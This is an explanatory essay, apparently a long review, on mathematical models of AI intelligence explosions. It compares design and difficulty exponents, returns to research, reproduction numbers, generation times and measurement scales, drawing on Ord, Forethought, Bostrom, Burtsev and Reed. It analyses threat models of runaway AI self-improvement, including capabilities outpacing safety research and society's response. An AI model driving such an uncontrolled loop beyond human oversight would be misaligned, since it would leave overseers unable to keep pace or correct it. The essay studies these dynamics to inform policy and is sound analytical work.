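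If a is smaller than p, the level of intelligence after t years is (1 + (p − a)t/p)^(1/(p − a)), which in the long run grows without limit in proportion to t^(1/(p − a)). When the gap between p and a is 1, intelligence rises in a straight line. When the gap is one half, it rises with the square of the elapsed time, and when the gap is 0.1, it rises with the tenth power, so "slowdown" includes some very rapid growth.

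If a exceeds p, the level after t years is (1 − t/T)^(−1/(a − p)), where T is p/(a − p) years. Intelligence passes every finite level before year T, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. If a is 2 and p is 1.5, T is three years, and intelligence reaches 2.25 after one year, 9 after two and 900 after 2.9.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would become infinite. He says modellers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before the date when its value becomes infinite. He adds that such a curve might cover a very large range of capabilities even if it fits for only a short time.

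The definite date also depends on the assumption that both relations are power laws, under which every acceleration leads to a singularity. Ord gives the example of growth at a speed proportional to I × log I, which is only slightly steeper than the exponential case. The growth rate then rises without limit, but intelligence stays finite at every date. Starting from level 10, intelligence would reach about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. He thinks this could happen if I stood for the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, though he considers the range of such cases narrow.

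### Naam's square law again

In Naam's case, a is 1 and p is 2, so the formula gives a speed of half a point a year at every level, and progress neither runs away nor levels off.

The same thing happens generation by generation. Baumbart's first entity inherits 1 unit of work, so it needs only 3 more to reach level 2. Each later entity also does 3 units of work per generation for every point of its intelligence, which gives the levels in the third column.

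| Successor | Each starts from nothing | Work accumulates | Gain over predecessor when work accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 2nd | 2.83 | 3.16 | 58% |
| 3rd | 3.36 | 4.41 | 40% |
| 4th | 3.67 | 5.72 | 30% |
| 10th | 3.99 | 14.0 | 11% |

The third successor exceeds the ceiling of 4. The gain per generation then rises slowly towards 1.5 points, and it takes about seventy generations to reach 100. Naam is therefore right that his assumptions about difficulty and design ability do not lead to a runaway, even without the plateau.

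His conclusion also depends on the assumption that a = 1. Under the same square law, growth would be steady if a designer twice as intelligent did four times as much work, and would accelerate if the designer did five times as much.

### Close to the threshold

An explosion in this model can be slow. Suppose a is 1, p is 0.9 and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling then takes 0.933 times as long as the last (2 to the power −0.1), so the next three take 0.93, 0.87 and 0.81 years. The infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.933) years, so the singularity comes after about 15 years. If the first doubling took a month, the singularity would come after about 15 months.

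The table shows how many doublings take place when a is 1 and the first takes a year.

| p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings after 5 years | After 10 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 5.9 | 16 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

After five years, the intelligence levels in the three rows are less than one and a half doublings apart. After ten years, intelligence has risen about 65,000-fold in the first row, 1,000-fold in the second and 220-fold in the third. Because measurements of AI capability are so rough, it would be hard for years to tell a loop slightly above the threshold from one slightly below it. The difference shows quickly further from the threshold. With p at 0.5, the singularity comes after 3.4 years.

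### Jones's equation and the return to research

Economists have an equation of the same form for research in general. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995, and Ord writes it as:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating or getting in the way of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 1.4 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta), which is above zero, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

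Rearranging the equation shows that the total research needed to reach technology level A, after allowing for duplication, rises as A^β, so β is a difficulty exponent. If β is 2, each doubling of the technology takes four times as much research as the last, so growth must slow down if the number of researchers is fixed. According to Ord, Jones explained steady growth by suggesting that better technology had also allowed the population to grow exponentially.

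Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same result takes half the computation. AI labour is then the computing power available for research multiplied by A. If computing power stays the same, doubling A allows twice as many copies to work at once, and their combined progress rises by a factor of 2^λ. Putting this into Jones's equation gives a speed proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), which is the earlier formula with λ as the design exponent and β as the difficulty exponent.

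Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1. Economists call this ratio the return to research, r, and in the terms used for Good's problem it is a/p. Doubling computing power speeds up the whole process but leaves r the same, so it doesn't affect whether growth accelerates.

In this version, the systems become cheaper to run but no better at thinking. Ord says it models an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent.

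Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates r with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same computers can run two systems. In one version, successive doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, so they last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In another, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, so they last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the model reaches its singularity after eight months.

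Twice as many systems write twice as many papers in both versions, so a is 1. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, p is 1.58 and r is 0.63. If it needs one and a half times as many, p is 0.58 and r is 1.71. If r were exactly 1, each doubling would need twice as many papers as the last and would take two months.

Forethought also calculates how quickly AI software would improve if its first doubling took a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly 30-fold improvement in just under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total. A loop below the threshold could therefore change a great deal in its first year if it started fast enough.

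### Two quantities called r

Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles. This equals λ/β if research effort has grown exponentially. If a fixed number of researchers carried on for longer instead, the number would be 1/β, because they would not get in each other's way any more than before. The two values are equal when λ is 1, as in the toy model.

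Forethought, a research organisation, also published Ord's August 2026 paper, in which r means 1 + λ − β. Ord's r and the return to research, λ/β, are each above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but their values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the return to research is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the return to research is still 2 but Ord's r is 1.25.

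These two cases have the same return to research but accelerate at different rates. Each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last when λ is 1, and 0.84 times as long in the other case. The pace depends on the difference between the exponents, which Ord's r captures and their ratio, the return to research, does not. But the ratio is easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues show that while technology grows at a steady rate, the return to research equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it can be calculated without knowing λ and β separately.

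### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort put into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The threshold formula has the same form, with I^a as the optimisation power and p × I^(p − 1), the work per point, as the recalcitrance.

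Recalcitrance here means the work needed to gain one more point of intelligence. It can fall while percentage growth still slows, as when a is 0.5 and p is 0.8. For percentage growth to accelerate, each doubling of intelligence must more than double the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance.

Bostrom's formula contains no threshold because it does not specify how optimisation power or recalcitrance depends on intelligence. A forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, objects that his definition of optimisation power is circular, since he comes closest to defining it when he relates it to recalcitrance and the rate of change. This is a fair complaint about the formula on its own, but measured values of a and p would answer it by making the formula's predictions testable.

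Another post, *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence Explosion Kinetics*, argues that the case for a fast takeoff must rest on a huge rise in optimisation power. The main reasons to expect low recalcitrance are that AI could draw on unused stocks of computing power and content, but the post describes these as one-off events that have probably already happened. A single drop in recalcitrance multiplies the speed once and does not change the exponents a and p.

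On the post's reading, Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise in two stages, first as people become interested and put more effort into the project, and then as the system becomes able to do most of the work of improving itself. His formula adds the effort of people and machines, whereas the design exponent counts only what the machine's own intelligence contributes. Extra people could therefore raise Bostrom's rate for years while a remained below p, as happened in the chip industry.

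### Total elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues define the total elasticity as the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when the level of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, counting every route by which the level affects the speed. Growth accelerates if the total elasticity exceeds 1. In the threshold formula, it is the exponent on I, 1 + a − p, so it exceeds 1 exactly when a exceeds p. It is the same quantity as Ord's r.

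They divide it into feedback loops. In the self-feedback loop, existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. This loop contributes 1 − p. In the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. This loop contributes a.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, then add the strengths together. Suppose that 1 per cent more efficient algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capable AI finds improvements 3 per cent faster. The core loop then contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the self-feedback loop contributes −0.8, the total is 0.7, and growth slows even though AI is helping a lot.

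The simple condition that λ/β must exceed 1 assumes that 1 per cent more efficiency brings 1 per cent more research effort. If it brought only half a per cent, for instance because some experiments needed computers that AI could not make more of, λ/β would have to exceed 2. The requirement would still be that a exceed p, but a would be half of λ.

The total elasticity can also include loops through the economy, which the simple formula leaves out. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues derive a version of the condition in which a/p from the core loop plus the contributions from the economic loops must exceed 1. In Naam's case the core loop contributes 0.5, so the economic loops would have to contribute another 0.5 just to keep growth steady.

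If AI earns the money for new chips, buying them is part of the loop, not an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues also do not assume constant elasticities, so an acceleration that satisfies the condition today could be temporary.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number like those used to study epidemics and chain reactions, such as k in Fermi's uranium pile. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. When it is below 1, the effect fades.

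Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen. His reproduction number is χa/σ, where a is the potential gain in research productivity from a more capable AI, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and every other step on the way to the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If his capability scale is the logarithm of I, then σ is the difficulty exponent p, χ times his a is the design exponent, and the reproduction number is the return to research. Burtsev also uses the letter r, but for the baseline productivity of research, which is neither of the quantities called r above.

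| Quantity | In terms of the two exponents | Growth accelerates if | Value when a = 1, p = 2 | Value when a = 1, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | a/p | above 1 | 0.5 | 1.11 |
| Reproduction number | a/p | above 1 | 0.5 | 1.11 |
| Total elasticity | 1 + a − p | above 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance | I^a ÷ (p × I^(p − 1)) | it rises faster than I | 0.5 at every level | 1.11 × I^1.1 |

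Burtsev notes that the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues is closely related to his own. The most useful difference is that his includes χ, the share of the potential gain that survives. Suppose the potential gain is 1.5 and σ is 1.2. The reproduction number is 0.75 if 60 per cent of the gain survives and 1.13 if 90 per cent does. A company could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by getting better at checking and adopting its AI's ideas, without making the AI more intelligent.

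In the basic model, more money, computers or staff would not change the reproduction number, because they speed up the feedback and the rise in difficulty by the same factor. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A well-funded field can improve rapidly below the threshold, and a field that has just crossed it may show no visible change. A delay before improvements feed back into research hides the change for longer but does not move the threshold.

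Burtsev's condition is also local, because it describes what happens to a small gain at the present level of capability. In his example, progress becomes harder without limit as capability approaches a frontier at 1, and σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 10 at four fifths of the way. If the surviving gain stayed at 5, the reproduction number would fall from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.5. He does not treat the frontier as permanent, because a major scientific advance could move it. A power law with fixed exponents cannot produce this kind of rise and fall, because a loop that starts above the threshold stays above it.

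Burtsev also extends the condition to several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose each improvement made in one of two identical laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements in the same laboratory and 0.4 in the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate made inside one company would put that company below the threshold even though the field was above it.

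## How the length of each design round limits growth

The threshold formula treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping the designer make the next. In practice, a new system can't help design its successor until it has been designed, trained and deployed. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which are short enough for a smooth equation to describe well. In AI development, a step can last months or years.

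### Smooth growth and growth in rounds

Under the smooth formula, an explosion occurs when a = 2 and p = 1. Reaching level I takes I units of work in total, a designer at level I does I² units a year, and the singularity comes exactly one year after a start at level 1. If a designer's work instead has no effect until the end of a round, and rounds last a year, a machine at level I builds a successor at level I + I², so the levels run 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. If rounds last a month, each adds a twelfth of I² to the level.

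| Time since the start | Smooth formula | Monthly rounds | Yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 11 months | 12 | 4.9 | 1 |
| 12 months | singularity | 6.9 | 2 |
| 18 months | – | 5.9 million | 2 |
| 5 years | – | a number trillions of digits long | 3.3 million |

For the first six months, the smooth formula and the monthly rounds nearly agree. They diverge as the singularity approaches, because a singularity requires ever faster feedback and monthly rounds allow feedback only once a month.

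Ord shows that no rate of improvement can produce a singularity if the rounds have a fixed length. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Doubling times can hide this. With yearly rounds, the doubling time in the table falls from twelve months to under eight, then to about four, then to about two. It heads towards zero, as it would before a singularity, even though every round lasts a year.

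### The two conditions

Ord borrows the term "generation time", the length of one trip round the loop, from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006, so the neutron count took about 1,155 generations to double. It doubled every two minutes, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If generations had been a thousand times shorter, the same k would have doubled the count about eight times a second.

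In Ord's model, each round of AI development has its own length and its own gain. He proves that such a loop has a finite-time singularity exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times of all the rounds, however many there are, add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because infinitely many steps then fit into a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

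If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds, each with a finite gain, take place before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the second fails, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, the loop completes infinitely many rounds by a definite date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

Rounds can keep getting shorter and still fail the first condition. Suppose the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the rounds instead take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year, and so on, the total never reaches 20 months, however many rounds there are.

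Ord uses two extreme loops to show that larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In the first, round n lasts 1/n of a year and multiplies the level A by 2^A. In the second, round n lasts slightly less, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds just 1/n to the level. Only the second loop has a singularity.

In practice, the first loop grows far faster. Starting from level 1, it reaches 2,048 in under two years, and the next round takes it to a number with 620 digits. The second loop takes more than 12,000 rounds and nearly ten years to gain its first ten points, and it reaches its singularity after about a century. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it rises over the decades people care about.

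### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, describes a loop in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The machine researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, and the speed doubles in every round, so the loop meets both conditions.

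The example assumes that each doubling takes as much work as the last, so p is zero, and that a is 1. If p were one half, each round would take 0.71 times as long as the one before, and the singularity would come after 6.8 years. If p were 1, every round would take two years.

The later rounds are implausibly short. The tenth would last 34 hours, and the twentieth would have to deliver a new generation of chips in two minutes. Ord notes practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce faster chips.

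Solomonoff himself used smooth equations and included the cost of the machines. He assumed that the price of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. The date of the "infinity point" then depends on spending. If each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the point comes after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after 11 years, and with a hundredth it comes after 21.5 years.

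Like later modellers, he expected the equations to break down before that point, and he thought the weakest assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold within those 11 years was very likely.

Ord's I × log I curve accelerates for ever without reaching a singularity. He also gives a simpler example, in which a measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting level after a year. Ord's smooth version of the curve, e^(0.05t²) after t months, gives about 1,300 because each gain starts compounding sooner. Both curves stay finite at every date, so a modeller who assumed a power law would wrongly predict a singularity.

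### Why rounds probably have a minimum length

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Among the loops he lists, the slowest is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips. That would take decades. Designing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and redesigning a scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work, can take seconds.

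The fastest loops improve only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its scaffold around the same model would probably soon run out of useful changes. Such a loop could meet the condition on generation times and still fail the condition on gains.

Each design round may have to include a training run, which took about three months for the best systems in early 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that these runs would get shorter as software improved. When training becomes twice as efficient, developers can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. On the note's central estimate, AI software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Developers would need a sixth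 doubling to halve the training time as well, so each doubling of the pace would take about 20 per cent longer.

The delay is larger if automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. In one version of the note's spreadsheet model, software reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days.

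These results are good evidence that retraining need not stop an acceleration, but the models don't include a minimum round length, so the results are not evidence against one. They also assume that developers can shorten a training run by spreading it over enough chips. According to the note, retraining could cause much longer delays if they can't. Seven halvings would cut a 100-day run to 19 hours, and seventeen would cut it to about a minute. By then, checking that the new system works would probably take longer than training it.

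### The phases of growth

Ord expects an explosion that reaches a minimum round length to pass through four phases. Adding a three-month minimum to Solomonoff's example illustrates them.

In the first phase, people do the research and computing speed doubles every two years. In the second, machines take over and the design rounds shorten from two years to one year, six months and then three months, so growth accelerates. In the third, every round lasts three months, so growth is exponential again, but eight times as fast as in the first phase. Computing speed rises 512-fold in the first five years after the machines take over and about 540 million-fold in the first ten. At the human pace, it would rise 32-fold in ten years.

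In the last phase, efficiency levels off. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that AI software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching effective limits. Software that doubled in efficiency four times a year would reach the lower limit in five years and the higher one in about thirteen.

The third phase assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor, and Ord gives little argument for this. Once the rounds in the example stop getting shorter, the machines can do more than one doubling's worth of design work in three months. If they could put all of that work to use, the next three rounds would bring two, eight and 2,048 doublings. Growth would keep accelerating until it reached a ceiling, and there would be no steady phase.

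Ord's version is more plausible if the machines spend most of each round waiting for factories, training runs or experiments rather than thinking, because faster thinking would then add little. He acknowledges that gains could follow other patterns. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, for example, the third phase would be a straight line.

### Acceleration without unlimited speed

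If rounds have a minimum length, the steps in Vinge's scenario must eventually stop getting shorter, whatever the values of a and p. Naam could therefore be right that AI won't ascend in the blink of an eye, even if he is wrong about how hard minds are to design.

Passing the threshold still matters, because a loop with a above p can accelerate as long as its gains grow enough to make up for rounds no longer getting shorter. With monthly rounds, the loop in the table goes from level 7 to nearly 6 million in six months. The level never becomes infinite, but as Dvorsky told Naam, nobody claims that it will. Ord points out that even Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely.

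A loop that falls short of the threshold could also be dangerous. Suppose automation makes research ten times as fast but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, so each year brings a decade of the progress people would have made alone. With Naam's values, a at 1 and p at 2, intelligence would reach level 6 after one year instead of ten. The percentage growth rate would still fall every year, as Naam expected. Ord thinks such a speed-up could introduce many of the dangers of an explosion. He argues that AI capabilities would probably advance faster relative to safety research, companies' deliberations and society's ability to respond.

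Solomonoff had a similar worry about a research community a hundred times as large as the human one. He asked readers to imagine a century of advances, from aeroplanes and relativity to fusion bombs and digital computers, arriving in a single year.

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for initial training and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Growth rates alone would not show whether the companies were still shortening their rounds.

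## How the scale used for intelligence changes the exponents

The design exponent a and the difficulty exponent p both describe what happens when intelligence doubles. Generation time can be measured in months, but intelligence has no comparable unit. "Twice as intelligent" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a scale, and that choice changes both exponents.

People disagree about what to measure. Most AI tests record the share of tasks that a system gets right. François Chollet, whom Ord cites, argues that intelligence is instead how efficiently a system uses data and computation to learn new abilities. Even if everyone accepted one definition, it would only rank the systems and wouldn't determine how far apart to place them.

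### One record on several scales

Measuring chess skill has this problem even though players have an agreed ranking. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 (counting a draw as half a win), and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. A player's rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength, and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths.

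If a program gains 50 rating points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its strength doubles every 2.4 years and is a thousand times as high after 24 years. Ord complains that papers describe chess programs as improving only linearly, unlike other fields, when the same record is also exponential if measured by strength.

Ratings also have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all the predictions the same, but the ratio between players originally rated 2,000 and 1,000 would fall from 2 to 1.5.

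Suppose that the program's designers need ten times as much total work for every 400 points they add to its rating. On the strength scale, ten times the strength takes ten times the work, so p is 1. On a scale that uses the square root of strength, p is 2. On the rating scale, the work rises exponentially, so p has no fixed value. Raising the rating by 1 per cent takes 12 per cent more total work at 2,000 points and 19 per cent more at 3,000.

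The same problem affects the singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad describes as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. If the average person gets half the questions on a test right, no machine can score more than twice as high. But if the score is instead the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, a machine that gets 99.9 per cent right scores about a thousand times as high as the average person.

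### What a change of scale leaves alone

Suppose two researchers rank minds in the same order, but one scores intelligence as I and the other as J = I^k. Reaching level I takes I^p units of work in total, and a designer's yearly output is I^a. Since I = J^(1/k), these are J^(p/k) and J^(a/k) on the second scale. Changing the scale divides both exponents by k, which changes neither their ratio a/p nor which one is larger.

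Naam's values are 1 for a and 2 for p. If k is 2, they become 0.5 and 1. Difficulty is then linear, which Naam treats as the threshold for a takeoff, but percentage growth still slows because a has also halved.

The comparison survives because intelligence drops out of it. Let W be all the design work done so far. The machines have then reached level W^(1/p), and at that level they do W^(a/p) units of work a year. Total work therefore grows at this speed:

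dW/dt = W^(a/p)

The formula no longer contains any measure of intelligence. If a/p, the return to research, is above 1, the total passes every finite amount within 1/(a/p − 1) years. When a is 2 and p is 1.5, that is three years on any scale. This also holds for scales that are not powers of each other, such as ratings and strengths, because a change of scale multiplies both local exponents by the same factor at every level.

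This does assume that the work of different minds can be added up in one unit. If no number of ordinary designers could do what one brilliant designer does, their work could not all be counted in researcher-years, and the formula would not hold.

The total elasticity, 1 + a − p, is less robust to a change of scale. If a = 2 and p = 1.5, it is 1.5 when intelligence is measured by I, 2 when it is measured by the square root of I, and 1.25 when it is measured by I². It stays above 1 on all three scales, so the conclusion doesn't change, but its size means little unless the scale is specified. This dependence on scale also explains the two loops that have the same return to research but accelerate at different rates, one with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and the other with both values halved. If A were only a score, they could be a single process measured on two scales. They are different processes because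 A is algorithmic efficiency, and doubling that has a definite meaning.

Cunningham and colleagues chose e^ECI as their scale for capability. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Each extra point multiplies capability by 2.72. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, so on this scale it is about nine million times as capable.

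The calculation works whether or not that figure is plausible. On the same scale, algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient make AI about 6.5 per cent more capable. If Cunningham and colleagues had divided the index by 10 before taking the exponential, the same efficiency gain would have raised capability by only 0.65 per cent. Each 1 per cent rise in capability would then have added ten times as much research effort, so the product of the two elasticities, which sets the strength of the loop, would have been the same.

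### Logarithms and the date of a singularity

Taking the logarithm of an intelligence scale changes the shape of a growth curve more than raising the scale to a power does. Intelligence that grows exponentially on the original scale grows linearly on the logarithmic one, so its percentage growth rate falls over time instead of staying constant. A finite-time singularity still occurs on the same date, because if a quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too.

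The table shows the loop with a = 2 and p = 1.5. In the last column, I is the average number of tasks a system attempts per mistake.

| Years | I | Square root of I | Natural logarithm of I | Share of tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 56% |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 2.9 | 900 | 30 | 6.8 | 99.9% |
| 3 | singularity | singularity | singularity | 100% |

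The percentage growth rate of I rises from the start. On the logarithmic scale, the percentage growth rate falls for the first 1.9 years, then rises. Someone who had watched only the logarithmic scale's rate for a year and a half would think the process was slowing down, even though its singularity was eighteen months away.

Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. He proves that similar measures always agree on whether there is a singularity, although they can disagree on whether growth is faster than exponential. But a minimum round length would prevent a singularity, so the measures are guaranteed to agree only about an outcome that probably won't occur. For a loop that speeds up for a while and then levels off, the return to research is the more useful quantity, because it does not depend on the scale at any stage.

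### Naam's definition

Baumbart's chart defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, a reasonable choice that makes a equal to 1 by definition. Raising scores to the power a converts any scale on which output follows a power law into Naam's scale and changes p to p/a. On Naam's scale, p is therefore one divided by the return to research. His square law is a claim that this return is 0.5, and his linear threshold is equivalent to a = p.

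Under this definition, the whole dispute is about the value of p, which depends partly on how much better a smarter designer is at research. This makes Naam's analogies harder to use, because the N in a scaling law may not track research ability. If the work of building a mind rises with the square of its score on a reasoning test, and research ability rises with the cube of that score, then p is two thirds on Naam's scale, and progress accelerates despite the square law.

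Naam's suggestion that the difficulty might be exponential has the same problem. In the chess example, the work rises exponentially with the rating but only in proportion to strength. To stop a takeoff on his terms, the work would have to rise exponentially with research ability itself, and problems such as the travelling salesman give no reason to expect that.

### When one measure runs away and another does not

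The share of tasks correct in the table reaches 100 per cent when the other measures reach infinity. It is not similar to them in Ord's sense, because it has a maximum. Ord's own example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. This can go to infinity without anything strange happening, because the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

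Ord compares this to the black hole that Karl Schwarzschild described in 1916. The equations had singularities at the hole's edge and at its centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge came only from the coordinates in use, whereas changing coordinates does not remove the one at the centre.

The time horizon, a popular measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, raises the same problem. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Ord says that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable, at any task length, on the sort of computer work METR tests. The system might still be poor at learning on the job or from few examples, or lack creativity. He also doubts that ever shorter design rounds would drive such measures to infinity, because a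 time horizon measures duration, not speed.

Algorithmic efficiency avoids the problem of units, but it has a version of the same gap. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process whose total computation is the sum of two stages, only one of which AI can improve. If each stage initially takes half the computation, even unlimited gains in the stage AI can improve would at most double the efficiency of the whole process.

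Unlimited efficiency would not guarantee general intelligence. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards correct answers. Ord points out that where no program can score the answers, performance may level off no matter how much computation is available. So even if the efficiency explosion in Forethought's models ran to completion, AI systems could still be worse than people at some kinds of work.

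### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capability that improves algorithms from the broad capability that produces economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into further improvement, so broad capability does not appear in the condition for accelerating efficiency. On Naam's scale, an acceleration in narrow capability alone would still count as an intelligence explosion.

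For the percentage growth of broad capability to accelerate as well, the total elasticity plus a second term, called a superelasticity, must exceed 1. The superelasticity is the percentage change in the effect of efficiency on broad capability when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the total elasticity is 1.3 and each 1 per cent gain in efficiency weakens that effect by 0.2 per cent, the sum is 1.1 and the growth of broad capability accelerates. If each gain weakens the effect by 0.5 per cent instead, the sum is 0.8 and the growth of broad capability slows, even as algorithms improve ever faster. Raising the scale of broad capability to a power doesn't change this condition, but taking its logarithm does.

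They think the effect could weaken because AI might surpass people at optimising algorithms but lack the data to do so in other practical fields. They also admit that this division is too simple, because an acceleration would probably cover much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that also improved performance in other fields.

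Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that the gains would spread quickly. He argues that AI systems get good at what they practise, and that practice requires a supply of real problems. Programs are text, so programmers leave behind the work itself, but for negotiating or running a company, the internet offers mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently does not help if the relevant data do not exist.

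He thinks simulations would not solve this, because the AI researchers could not judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. Some information, such as what customers turn out to want, does not exist until a product reaches the market. He notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. An isolated data centre of AI researchers might therefore raise its test scores without limit while its real abilities outside AI research hardly changed.

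Reed admits that his claim about the missing data is partly a guess. The SWE-bench figure also supports a broader conclusion than he wants, because coding is the field he considers best supplied with practice. If test scores mislead there, the narrow loop may also be weaker than it looks.

Reed gives a weak reply to the objection that AI researchers might invent a learning method so fast that a system could pick up any new skill after leaving the data centre. Reed doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. But they could withhold everything about a field with plentiful records, such as a board game or a programming language, and time how long each method took to learn it from scratch. A method that did well might still fail at negotiation, but the test would measure learning, which a fixed set of questions does not.

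## How much design ability extra intelligence brings

People who agree on how hard the next mind will be to design can still expect different futures if they disagree about how much intelligence improves design ability. Baumbart avoids this question by defining intelligence as research ability, which fixes the design exponent a at 1. On any other scale, a has to be estimated from evidence, and most of the evidence people offer is indirect.

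### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers bases his case for an intelligence explosion on the proportionality thesis. In his formal version, a system's design capacity is the intelligence of the best system it can create. Under the thesis, if one designer is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, its best creation must be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the other's. This rules out the shrinking gains that would stall Good's chain of machines.

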